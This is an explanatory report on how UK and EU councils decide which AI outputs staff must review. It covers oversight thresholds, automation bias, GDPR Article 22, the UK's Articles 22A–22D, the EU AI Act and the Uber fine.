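# Human oversight thresholds for AI systems serving the public: when a staff or council override should be required

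## What is a human oversight threshold in a public service?

A human oversight threshold is the rule that sets which of an AI system's outputs or actions a person must review and which may go ahead without review. Public bodies need such a rule once they let AI deal with residents. UK local councils are a good example because one council may run waste collection, local taxation, housing and social care, and a resident may reach all of them through the same phone number or chat window. Residents elect councillors, who set policy for staff to carry out. Many councils now also run a public-facing assistant, a chat or voice system that talks to residents directly.

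Four ordinary contacts show how much the stakes vary:

- A resident asks which day the council collects the bins.
- A resident reports that the crew missed their bin.
- A resident on a low income applies for a reduction in council tax, the local tax on homes, and the council refuses.
- A resident writes, late in the afternoon, that they will be homeless tonight.

A wrong bin day means a full bin for another week or two. A wrong refusal leaves a household with a bill it may not be able to pay, and a badly handled message in the last case may leave someone on the street. It would not be sensible for staff to check every AI output in all four cases, or to check none, so the council has to decide which ones they check.

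### What the AI does

The threshold should depend on both the subject of the request and the AI's job, which may be to answer a question, record a report, advise staff, decide a case or act on one.

Telling residents their bin day is an example of answering. Lichfield District Council in Staffordshire does this in two ways. On the phone, live chat and WhatsApp, the system matches a resident's query to a response the customer services team has already written, according to the council's *Our digital assistant*. On the website, the search assistant composes a summary from the council's own pages. Staff check the pre-written responses in advance, but the summaries go straight to residents. Composed answers can be badly wrong. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found New York's MyCity chatbot telling business owners that they could withhold employees' tips and refuse cash, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'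 *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). The city pointed to its disclaimers, but owners would have needed to know the law already to spot the mistakes.

Taking a report of a missed bin is an example of recording. Auckland Council in New Zealand launched an assistant in 2026 that takes reports of missed collections, graffiti, roaming dogs and party noise, asks follow-up questions and can analyse a photograph. If it files the wrong address, the crew goes to the wrong street and the resident will probably complain again, so errors like this tend to be found without anyone looking for them.

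AI may only advise on the council tax reduction. In spring 2026 several London boroughs worked with LOTI, the London Office of Technology and Innovation, on "agentic" AI, which plans and carries out several steps by itself. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* describes a layer in front of a council's existing case systems. It guides the resident through the application, asks for missing evidence, summarises the submission, flags risks and hands staff a structured pack. Council tax enquiries are one of the intended uses.

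Staff still make the decision in that design, but before an officer sees a recommendation, the software has already selected which data count and drawn inferences from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). An officer who accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, has in effect let the machine decide. The same software can therefore be an adviser to one officer and the real decision-maker for another, and a threshold based only on its official role won't reflect that difference.

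AI makes the decision when it refuses the reduction itself and the letter goes out. It acts when it changes something outside the conversation, such as by booking a second bin collection or a hotel room for the night. The Local Government Association's *OSCAR* case study describes Peterborough City Council's plan to move its resident-facing platform along this range. A "Librarian" phase answers common questions, "Specialist" tools carry out transactions, and a "Concierge" then carries out transactions across several services. A later "Guardian" phase starts services from events or data. This last phase raises a new difficulty for oversight because the resident has not asked for anything, so there may be no conversation in which they could ask for a person. Peterborough places itself in the first two phases, with the third close to launch.

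Most councils seem to be at an earlier stage. The Local Government Association's *State of the Sector* (2025) covers 104 English councils. Of these, 95% were using or exploring AI, though 52% said they were at the beginning of the process. Among the 94 that had tried AI in at least one function, 84% had tried it in back-office work such as minutes and procurement, 21% in advice and benefits, and 19% in housing. The 104 councils are a third of the 317 that the association approached, and it warns against treating them as representative. Roughly 30 of the answers come unchanged from an earlier round of the survey.

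In *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils*, Eichler (2026) described a study of 208 UK councils, many of them still in the earliest stages of digital development. In *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and found that the most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation. Other uses included chatbots for information and triage.

### How a person can be involved

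Writers on oversight borrow terms from engineering and often use them loosely. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group wrote in 2019, list three approaches: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The first two describe how someone handles the flow of cases, while human in command means control over the whole system, including whether to use it.

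Human in the loop means a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. In the council tax case, the AI drafts a refusal, and the letter stays in a queue until an officer approves it, even if that means waiting for the officer to return from leave.

Human on the loop means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency describes this as suitable for AI that takes actions, provided the system keeps logs that a person can audit. It works well for reports of missed bin collections. The assistant files reports all day, and a supervisor who sees forty from one estate in an hour can work out that a lorry has broken down, stop the individual call-outs and send another crew.

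Later still, staff can review what the system has already done. They might read a sample of last week's answers about bin days and find that the assistant has been giving out the old holiday timetable. Correcting it is too late for residents who already have the wrong answer, but it protects everyone who asks next.

An override happens when a person changes, rejects or stops what the AI produced. For example, an officer notices that the payslips behind an AI's draft refusal come from a job that ended in March, and grants the reduction the applicant asked for. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) similarly divides interventions into overriding, suspending and disregarding an output.

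Escalation means passing a case or conversation from the AI to a member of staff. For example, if a resident will be homeless tonight, the assistant should pass them to a housing officer, along with the details they have already given. Escalation is easily confused with an override because both bring in a person, but an override changes the outcome of a case, while escalation changes who handles it and leaves the outcome open. A council could therefore have excellent escalation and still employ officers who never overrule a recommendation.

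### Staff, managers and councillors

People can step in at three levels, and each level can see things that the others cannot.

Staff work on one case and know, or can find out, that a resident's payslips are out of date. A staff override settles that resident's application but does not change the system, so the same fault may recur in the next application.

Managers can intervene across a whole service. They can withdraw a faulty bin timetable, require approval for a category of letters that used to go out unchecked, or switch the assistant off for an afternoon. The Digital Transformation Agency asks for "kill switches" and a way to return to the last safe state. The EDPS would also give operators a "stop-the-line" power to pause the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. This would let a junior employee stop the whole system, which makes sense when a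 fault is spreading quickly and the manager is unavailable.

Councillors decide whether a system runs and on what terms. For example, they decide whether an assistant should take homelessness enquiries, or how much to spend on people to check it. An override that applies to the whole service is a council override, whoever orders it.

Amsterdam's experience shows why case-by-case review cannot replace an oversight threshold. The city built a system called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. Early tests exposed disparities between groups, and officials adjusted the training data. In a pilot between June and August 2023, the bias returned in a different direction, and women and Dutch nationals were significantly more likely to be wrongly flagged, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Amsterdam shelved the pilot that November. A caseworker reviewing one flagged application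 could not have found this bias, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many files.

The levels can also conflict. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

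### Four kinds of threshold

Councils can choose which work a person reviews by the type of decision, the system's confidence, an event in the conversation, or sampling.

A threshold by type of decision is the simplest to state. Newham Council in east London promises that a trained officer makes or reviews any decision that affects a person's rights, access to services or outcomes, and that a person can override it. A UN toolbox for cities, launched in November 2026, applies the same principle through a "traffic light" system, with light safeguards for drafting and transcription and much stricter ones where AI affects legal rights, public safety or essential services. Under either scheme, a person must be involved in the council tax refusal but not in the bin day question. The law also requires human involvement in some decisions. The council can publish a rule of this kind, and residents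 can hold staff to it. Its weakness is that the type of case is not always clear at the start. Someone who first asks how to pay council tax in instalments may mention, six messages later, that the bailiffs are coming and the landlord wants them out.

A confidence threshold uses a score that the system attaches to its own output, often a percentage. The council picks a cut-off, say 90%, and sends everything below it to staff. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that outputs scored 90% are right about nine times in ten, and if the system has a way to pass cases to a person. The EDPS warns that a system without one may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway. In its example, which is close to the council tax case, an automated check on welfare eligibility should alert an operator when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. Even a well-calibrated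 score measures only the chance of error, not the harm an error would cause, so a 95% score is a weaker reason to skip review for a refusal than for an answer about bin day.

An event threshold responds to something that happens during a contact. Bradford's assistant for adult social care, Annie, has a monitoring layer that flags any conversation raising a safeguarding issue, meaning a sign that someone may be at risk of abuse or neglect. The Local Government Association's *Bradford Council* case study adds that the council audits all conversations in full. For the resident who is homeless tonight, this threshold matters most, because it can operate within seconds, whichever service the conversation began in. It works only if the system recognises the event. A rule that looks for the word "homeless" will miss the person who writes that their partner has changed the locks.

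Sampling selects some outputs for review regardless of their content. The EDPS suggests a defined rate, such as 10% of decision logs, with both favourable and unfavourable outcomes in the sample. If the assistant mishandles twenty conversations in a month and staff read a random 10% of all conversations, they have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one of the twenty, but only a 10% chance of seeing any particular one. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a service has a problem, but a very poor way to protect a person who needs urgent help.

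A council can use several kinds of threshold together. In the council tax case, officers could review every proposed refusal because of the type of decision, and also sample one in ten approvals. Applicants who are refused have a reason to complain, but people who are charged too little rarely report it, so without the sample those errors could go unnoticed for years.

### Too little review, and too much

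If the threshold lets too much through, residents get wrong answers and wrong decisions, as they did in New York. Staff can check more, but the time this takes may cancel the saving that justified the AI. Inside Housing's *Councils must have good data before embedding AI into operations* reports an example that the government official Jason Kitcat gave at a Local Government Association conference. A colleague had told him that in pilots at HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, using the AI with a person to check its output cost more than the old process. The account is second-hand and has no figures, and Kitcat expected the costs to fall in time.

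The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) points out that speeding up one step does not automatically speed up the whole process when work still has to wait for approval or human judgement. If AI drafts council tax letters in seconds and one officer approves them, the letters can go out only as fast as the officer can approve them. Demand may also rise, since residents now use AI to write their own applications and challenges, and LOTI expects some boroughs to struggle with the volume.

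Reviewing more cases can also make each review less reliable. Suppose an officer has 200 draft letters to approve in a day and spends two minutes on each, or six hours and forty minutes in total. If one draft in fifty is wrong, four errors lie among 196 letters that deserve approval, so the officer can reasonably expect the next one to be fine. The EDPS checklist addresses this with a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks, and deliberately planted errors to keep reviewers alert. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop* describes growing doubt about the standard argument that having an officer in the process both keeps a system from being fully automated and protects against its errors.

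*Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), from MHCLG Digital, the digital team of England's housing ministry, reports that housing officers say they spend a lot of their time drafting and searching for information. AI could give them more time for homeless people, but not if they spend the hours saved on drafting proofreading the drafts instead.

Some responses to the difficulty restrict how the AI is used instead of adjusting the threshold. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go live until its makers have fixed it. Fenning treats supervision as essential and accepts that councils will have to leave some uses alone because checking costs too much or an error would do too much damage. Bruno Bossola, who runs technology at the software firm Meterian, proposes a test that a council could carry out in an afternoon. The council would give the work to whoever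 covers for the usual reviewer, plant a plausible omission in it, and time how long that person takes to investigate using the records they would really have. If checking takes more hours than the team has, Bossola would narrow what the AI is allowed to do until the team can supervise it.

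## Which decisions does the law say a person must make or review?

In the EU and the UK, the main rules on human review come from data protection law. They apply only when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person, such as refusing a benefit, or an effect of similar weight. When decisions fall outside these rules, the council doesn't have to involve a person in each case, though other duties still apply.

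The EU and the UK had the same rule on automated decisions until February 2026. EU organisations still need a specific legal ground before they leave a significant decision to software. UK organisations can now usually do so if they offer human review afterwards to anyone who asks. The EU's AI Act regulates systems instead of individual decisions, and its human oversight duties don't apply yet.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

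The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, EU regulators read the article as a prohibition, so an organisation breaks the law by making such a decision even if nobody objects. A French law of 1978 had already stopped courts from basing decisions that assess someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

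There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception is of little use to a council deciding on a council tax reduction, because residents don't pay tax under a contract. Consent isn't much better, because a household that needs the money can't easily refuse. The council would therefore need legislation that authorises the automated decision, and an internal policy would probably not be enough.

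Organisations that rely on contract or consent to make an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When legislation authorises the decision, it must also provide the protection. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the right to human intervention as one measure such legislation may include. To use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, the organisation needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

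Organisations also have to tell people that a decision is automated and give them meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret has to put its claim to a regulator or court. A council buying software therefore needs a supplier willing to let it explain why it refused someone.

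These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. In the four cases from the last section, this is the council. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London councils, notes that under EU case law an organisation can't avoid responsibility by contracting out the technical part of a decision. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, a supplier can also come under Article 22 if its score largely determines the outcome.

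Article 22 may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, an organisation could automate a decision even where a person could have made it. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

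### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions in breach of the existing GDPR rule. This was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. The Dutch regulator found that the software deactivated accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The regulator found a breach of Article 22, and also of Article 13, which requires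 organisations to inform people when they collect their data.

The software flagged possible fraud when, for example, a driver seemed to be taking a detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both involve guessing the driver's intention, so the software could be wrong. A driver might have taken a longer route because a road was closed, which a human reviewer could have found out by asking.

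The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights group, which complained to the French regulator, the CNIL. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

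Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The company told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also said its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* points out that the regulator and the company disagree about what happened to drivers with low ratings, and that an appeal would test this.

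Uber's fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled in court or were being challenged by companies. But even if Uber wins the argument about permanent deactivation, it reportedly defends the temporary suspensions on the grounds that they were short, not that a person made them.

A council might automatically pause a benefit payment while it checks for fraud and treat the pause as a step before the real decision, but the resident's rent would still be due. The Uber finding suggests that an EU regulator could treat the pause itself as a significant decision, depending on how long it lasted and what the resident lost.

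### The UK since February 2026

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the change a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, 2026).

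The new articles are in the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and keeps the EU's idea of a significant decision. When an organisation makes a decision that meets both definitions, Article 22C requires it to:

- give the person information about the decision,
- let them make representations about it,
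- let them obtain human intervention,
- let them contest it.

A council can now send out an automated council tax refusal that no officer has read, relying on its ordinary legal basis for public tasks, as long as it provides all four safeguards. An officer gets involved after the decision rather than before it, and only if the applicant asks.

Something close to the old rule still applies to decisions based on sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation can't make a solely automated significant decision "based entirely or partly" on data about matters such as health, ethnicity, religion or sex life unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second is that there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

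The word "partly" could extend the rule to a lot of council work. Suppose two neighbours with the same income apply for a reduction, and one includes a letter about a disability payment. If the system uses that letter, an officer may have to decide that refusal but not the other. The council can't always tell in advance which applications will contain health information, especially if the form has a free-text box. The safest course may be for an officer to decide every refusal, which is what the council would have done before the law changed.

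Article 22B also stops organisations from making these decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes. According to Shoosmiths, this basis is for private organisations, so the restriction should matter less to councils.

Under Article 22D, ministers can decide by regulation, without a new Act, whether particular cases count as having meaningful human involvement and whether particular kinds of decision count as significant. They can also add to the safeguards. Parliament has to approve the regulations.

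#### What the regulator counts as a decision

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026; "ADM" is automated decision-making) describes a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. The system has to evaluate personal information in some way. If a person has set a simple rule and the software only applies it, the person made the decision. The ICO's example is a shop that chooses which payment cards to accept and has software reject the others.

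This is harder to apply to a council tax reduction. If the software compares an undisputed income with a published limit, the council could argue that people made the decision when they set the limit. That argument might not succeed, because Uber's software also compared drivers' ratings with a minimum, and the Dutch authority still treated the result as an automated decision. If an AI reads the payslips, works out the income and flags a payslip as unreliable, it is clearly evaluating the applicant. Much of the work councils want to give to AI is of this second kind.

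Significance is easier to judge in this case. The ICO lists refusing a benefit and determining how much tax someone owes as legal effects. For borderline decisions, it asks organisations to consider the effect on things such as the person's finances, housing, health and access to essential services. A decision that is minor for most people can be significant for someone at risk. If an organisation can't reliably tell whom a decision will seriously affect, the ICO tells it to apply the safeguards to everyone. That could set a council's threshold well below what the average case would need.

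None of this is final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May.

#### Relying on residents to ask

A right to challenge protects only the people who use it. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land. The survey didn't cover the UK, but there's no obvious reason to expect UK residents to know their newer rights better. A refusal letter that clearly explains how to reach an officer would help, but a person who can't cope with the letter would still get no review.

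Courts and the ICO also haven't settled what a council must do when a resident asks for a review. Shoosmiths asks whether a person must make the decision again, or whether someone could check the settings and rerun the system. If a rerun is enough, an applicant whose payslips the system misread might get the same refusal twice.

Shoosmiths expects the duty to explain the logic of automated decisions to put some organisations off making them. In 2023 the ICO reviewed how councils used automation for benefits and housing allocation and had no concerns, largely because it found no decisions made without human involvement. Shoosmiths thinks this will change if councils use their new freedom.

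Government guidance is stricter than the law. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, a voluntary guide for civil servants, lists fully automated decision-making among the uses to avoid and urges caution over significant decisions. It also calls for a person to review irreversible actions, such as sending emails or modifying records, before generative AI carries them out. The government last updated the guide in February 2025, when Article 22 still applied, so part of its reasoning is out of date. The advice about irreversible actions doesn't depend on Article 22, though, and it also covers actions that aren't decisions.

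#### Other countries

PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator adopted an approach similar to the UK's in 2026. It lets people contest a decision before a person with authority to reverse it. In the United States, a proposed federal law, the SECURE Data Act, would let people opt out of profiling that drives decisions about healthcare, housing or employment. California has already made rules on automated decisions, and Rijo says the duties under them begin on 1 January 2027. Those rules apply to businesses, so they don't set out when a Californian city official must review a refusal.

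### The EU AI Act

The AI Act works more like product safety law. It puts duties on providers, who develop or sell AI systems, and on deployers, who use them, such as a council that buys a benefits tool. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits and services, so a tool that recommends refusing a means-tested council tax reduction would probably qualify.

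Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to Shoosmiths, overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

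Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must check an identification before anyone acts on it. A benefits system could therefore meet Article 14 if an officer monitors it and can step in, but the council could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR by sending out refusals that no officer has read.

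Adding an officer also has different effects under the two laws. If the officer genuinely decides each case, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Under the AI Act, the system can still be high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to classify them as lower-risk, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Shoosmiths had described whether and when a person has input as an important factor in the classification. The Commission hadn't adopted final guidelines by late November 2026.

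Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt. A tool that sorts an application's attachments into the right order might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which is using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability or economic situation. LOTI's design for London boroughs could lose the exemption if the risks it flags are about the applicant. Providers who rely on the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system.

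#### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. For the uses listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027.

Public authorities have a different timetable for systems that are already in use:

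- A system that enters the market or goes into service on or after 2 December 2027 must comply from the start.
- A system already on the market or in service before then must comply by 2 August 2030, if public authorities are its intended users.
- An older system must comply sooner if its design changes significantly after 2 December 2027.

Whether the later deadline applies depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market, not when a particular council bought it. If a provider launches a benefits tool in March 2027 and a council buys an identical copy in 2029, the council's copy still benefits from the later deadline. Providers often replace the underlying AI model, and whether a replacement is a "significant change" in design will probably depend on the case. A council could reasonably ask its supplier about this before accepting an update.

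Some parts of the AI Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, whether it answers questions about bins or handles benefits. Providers and deployers must also take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the July regulation makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

Non-EU organisations come under the Act if their system's output is used in the EU. This would rarely apply to a UK council answering its own residents.

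### The four cases

The table shows how the rules would apply to the cases from the last section if an EU council and a UK council offered the same services.

| Contact | EU: GDPR Article 22 | EU: AI Act | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about bin day | Doesn't apply, as there's no decision about the resident | Not high-risk, but the resident must know it's AI | Don't apply |
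| Report of a missed bin | Doesn't normally apply | Not high-risk, but the resident must know it's AI | Don't normally apply |
| Refusal of a council tax reduction | A person must decide unless an exception applies, most likely under legislation | Probably high-risk, with oversight duties from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for existing systems | No officer needed in advance if the council provides the safeguards, with stricter conditions for sensitive data |
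| Resident homeless tonight | Applies if the system itself decides on housing help | Probably high-risk if its purpose is to assess eligibility for help | Safeguards apply if the system itself decides, with stricter conditions for sensitive data |

A system handling a missed-bin report could be making a decision about the resident if it used their past reports to classify them as probably lying and refused a second collection. It would be evaluating them much as Uber's software evaluated drivers. The effect would be too small to count for most people, but it might be significant for someone who relies on the council to collect medical waste.

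The homelessness case is more worrying. If the assistant concludes that the resident doesn't qualify for emergency housing and tells them so, this is probably a significant decision, and the rules above apply. But the assistant might fail to recognise the emergency and simply reply with a link to the housing register. It hasn't then evaluated the resident's claim, so there may be no decision for them to contest, even though they've had no help. The law on automated decisions is therefore weakest on the failure that could do the most immediate harm, and a council would need its own rule for passing the conversation to staff.

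### What still applies when there is no decision

Public-facing assistants mostly give information, such as opening hours or how to apply for a permit, and take reports of problems like potholes. These tasks don't involve making decisions about a person. Even New York's MyCity chatbot, which gave bad legal advice, would probably have fallen outside Article 22 and the new UK articles if a European city had run it, because it gave general information and made no decisions about the people using it.

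Some general duties still apply, including the UK's data protection principles. Shoosmiths lists these principles, which cover any use of personal data and include fairness, accuracy and transparency. An assistant that records a resident's address wrongly may breach the accuracy principle. The principle doesn't apply when an assistant gives a resident last year's holiday timetable, because a timetable isn't personal data.

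Residents also have a right under Article 21 of the UK GDPR to object when a council uses their data for a public task, and the council must tell them about it. If someone objects, the council must stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override their interests. The right also applies when AI advises an officer, a situation the rules on solely automated decisions don't cover. Shoosmiths argues that a human has to consider the objection, so there is some human review even when no automated decision is involved. That review may cover only the purpose and nature of the system, not what happened in the resident's case.

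Public law adds duties that apply even when no personal data is used. Councils may have to give reasons for their decisions and publish their criteria, and they can delegate their powers only within limits. Shoosmiths notes that courts have decided few cases on transparency, so it is uncertain how far the transparency duties go. Central government must publish records of the algorithms it uses in public decisions, but councils don't yet have to.

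The equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 is more demanding. Public bodies must have due regard to the need to avoid discrimination and promote equality, and they can't delegate this duty to a supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied it to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. There was evidence that such software could be biased, but the manufacturer cited commercial confidentiality and wouldn't disclose the details needed to test its software for bias. The court found this understandable but held that it didn't enable the police to meet their own duty.

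The same reasoning could apply to a council's phone assistant that often misunderstands callers with certain accents. Even if no single call involved a decision, the council would still need to test the assistant with different groups of callers, and a supplier's refusal to share information wouldn't excuse it from doing so.

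## When does a human review count in law?

A council can quite cheaply add an officer to the end of an automated process. If the officer genuinely reviews each refusal, the council falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions in both the EU and the UK, but it doesn't if the officer just clicks "approve". In designs like LOTI's for the London boroughs, where staff make the final decision, the council's legal position therefore depends on whether its officers genuinely review the refusals.

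If the review turns out to be a formality, an EU council has probably broken the law, because the exceptions to Article 22 rarely suit public services. A UK council may have been free to automate the decision, but it owed the applicant the four safeguards, and it's unlikely to have provided them if it believed an officer was deciding. Article 22C gives people a right to human intervention only when the decision was solely automated. A council that wrongly records an automated decision as an officer's may therefore refuse a request for human review when no real review has taken place. The applicant might still have an ordinary appeal, if they know about it. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

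### Token reviews and decisive scores

In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators called for human oversight to be meaningful and not a token gesture. By 2019 both they and the ICO were advising that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and shouldn't "routinely" apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). An officer might agree with the software every time because its recommendations are good, or because the officer never looks at the files. The outcomes are the same either way, so a regulator has to find out what the officer did.

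In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. It doesn't lend money itself, so a narrower reading would have treated only the bank as making a decision. The court instead looked at how much the outcome depended on the score. The score still counts as an automated decision when a bank employee signs the refusal letter, if the score had already determined the outcome.

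The same could happen with a risk flag on a council tax application. If officers refuse nearly everyone the software flags and grant nearly everyone else, a regulator could reasonably treat the flag as the decision. No fixed percentage defines "strongly", though, and close agreement between officers and the flag may only mean that the flag is accurate. UK courts can take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it, since it came after Brexit.

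### The parts of the test

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 lists several criteria for meaningful human involvement. The ICO doesn't treat the list as complete, and it expects reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. A review could meet most of the criteria and still not count as meaningful involvement.

The reviewer must be able to change the outcome. The ICO asks that reviewers have the ability to influence the result and the discretion and authority to alter it. These can differ, for example when the software has a "reject" button but the team's manager demands a written explanation each time anyone presses it. Poland's employment advisers were in a similar position because their managers discouraged changes.

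The reviewer must also be competent, which the ICO describes as having the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. An experienced council tax officer may know the rules about income but not know that the software sometimes treats weekly payslips as monthly ones. The software's developer may know about this error but have no say over the application. In the ICO's view, designing a system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions, because design happens long before anyone applies. Entering the data, such as by scanning payslips, doesn't count either.

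The ICO expects reviewers to take into account the relevant data and factors behind a decision. In its example of a review that counts, a clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Attendance records are simple enough to review this way. Review is harder when the system profiles people, because the reviewer may be unable to explain or challenge the result, and the ICO tells organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling.

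AI summaries create a similar difficulty. If the software misreads a payslip, its summary will contain the wrong income and look consistent with the refusal. An officer who reads only the summary can't discover the mistake, however careful they are.

Time isn't one of the ICO's listed criteria, and the draft sets no minimum review time, but the criteria are hard to meet without enough of it. Two minutes may be enough for an applicant with one payslip but far too little for a self-employed cleaner who has sent in a year of invoices.

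Finally, the reviewer has to actually consider the case. The ICO doesn't accept occasional spot checks as enough, because some decisions would go out unchecked. Those decisions are therefore still automated, even with sampling or "human on the loop" monitoring.

A council that sends only its refusals to an officer could still be making solely automated significant decisions when it approves benefits. The ICO counts approving a benefit, as well as refusing one, as a decision with a legal effect, and an approval can be for less money than the applicant should have received. A UK council would then have to offer the safeguards to approved applicants too, and an EU council would need one of the exceptions.

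The human review has to happen before the council applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. A person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it, which isn't meaningful involvement in the original decision. The same is true of an officer who reads a refusal only after the letter has gone out.

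The ICO also asks organisations to keep a record of how the person was involved. A council whose records show only that an officer logged in and clicked a button would struggle to prove that the officer considered the case.

#### When the AI takes several steps

When AI agents carry out a series of tasks, a check by one officer at the end may not be enough. The regulator opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the regulator expects organisations to assess the whole workflow and doesn't assume that human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is meaningful. It also wants people involved at "critical moments", and logs that let the organisation reconstruct what happened.

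A council could adapt LOTI's design, in which the software asks applicants for missing evidence, so that it also closes any application whose bank statement hasn't arrived within fourteen days. The officer might carefully consider every application on their screen, but would never see one from an applicant who couldn't get a statement in time. The software would already have decided that person's case without any human involvement.

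### Is the UK guidance final?

The ICO's new guidance on automated decision-making still seems to be a draft. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version, though Arnold & Porter had expected it in the summer. The previous guidance will stay available until the new version is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Councils therefore have guidance written for the old Article 22 and a draft that could still change.

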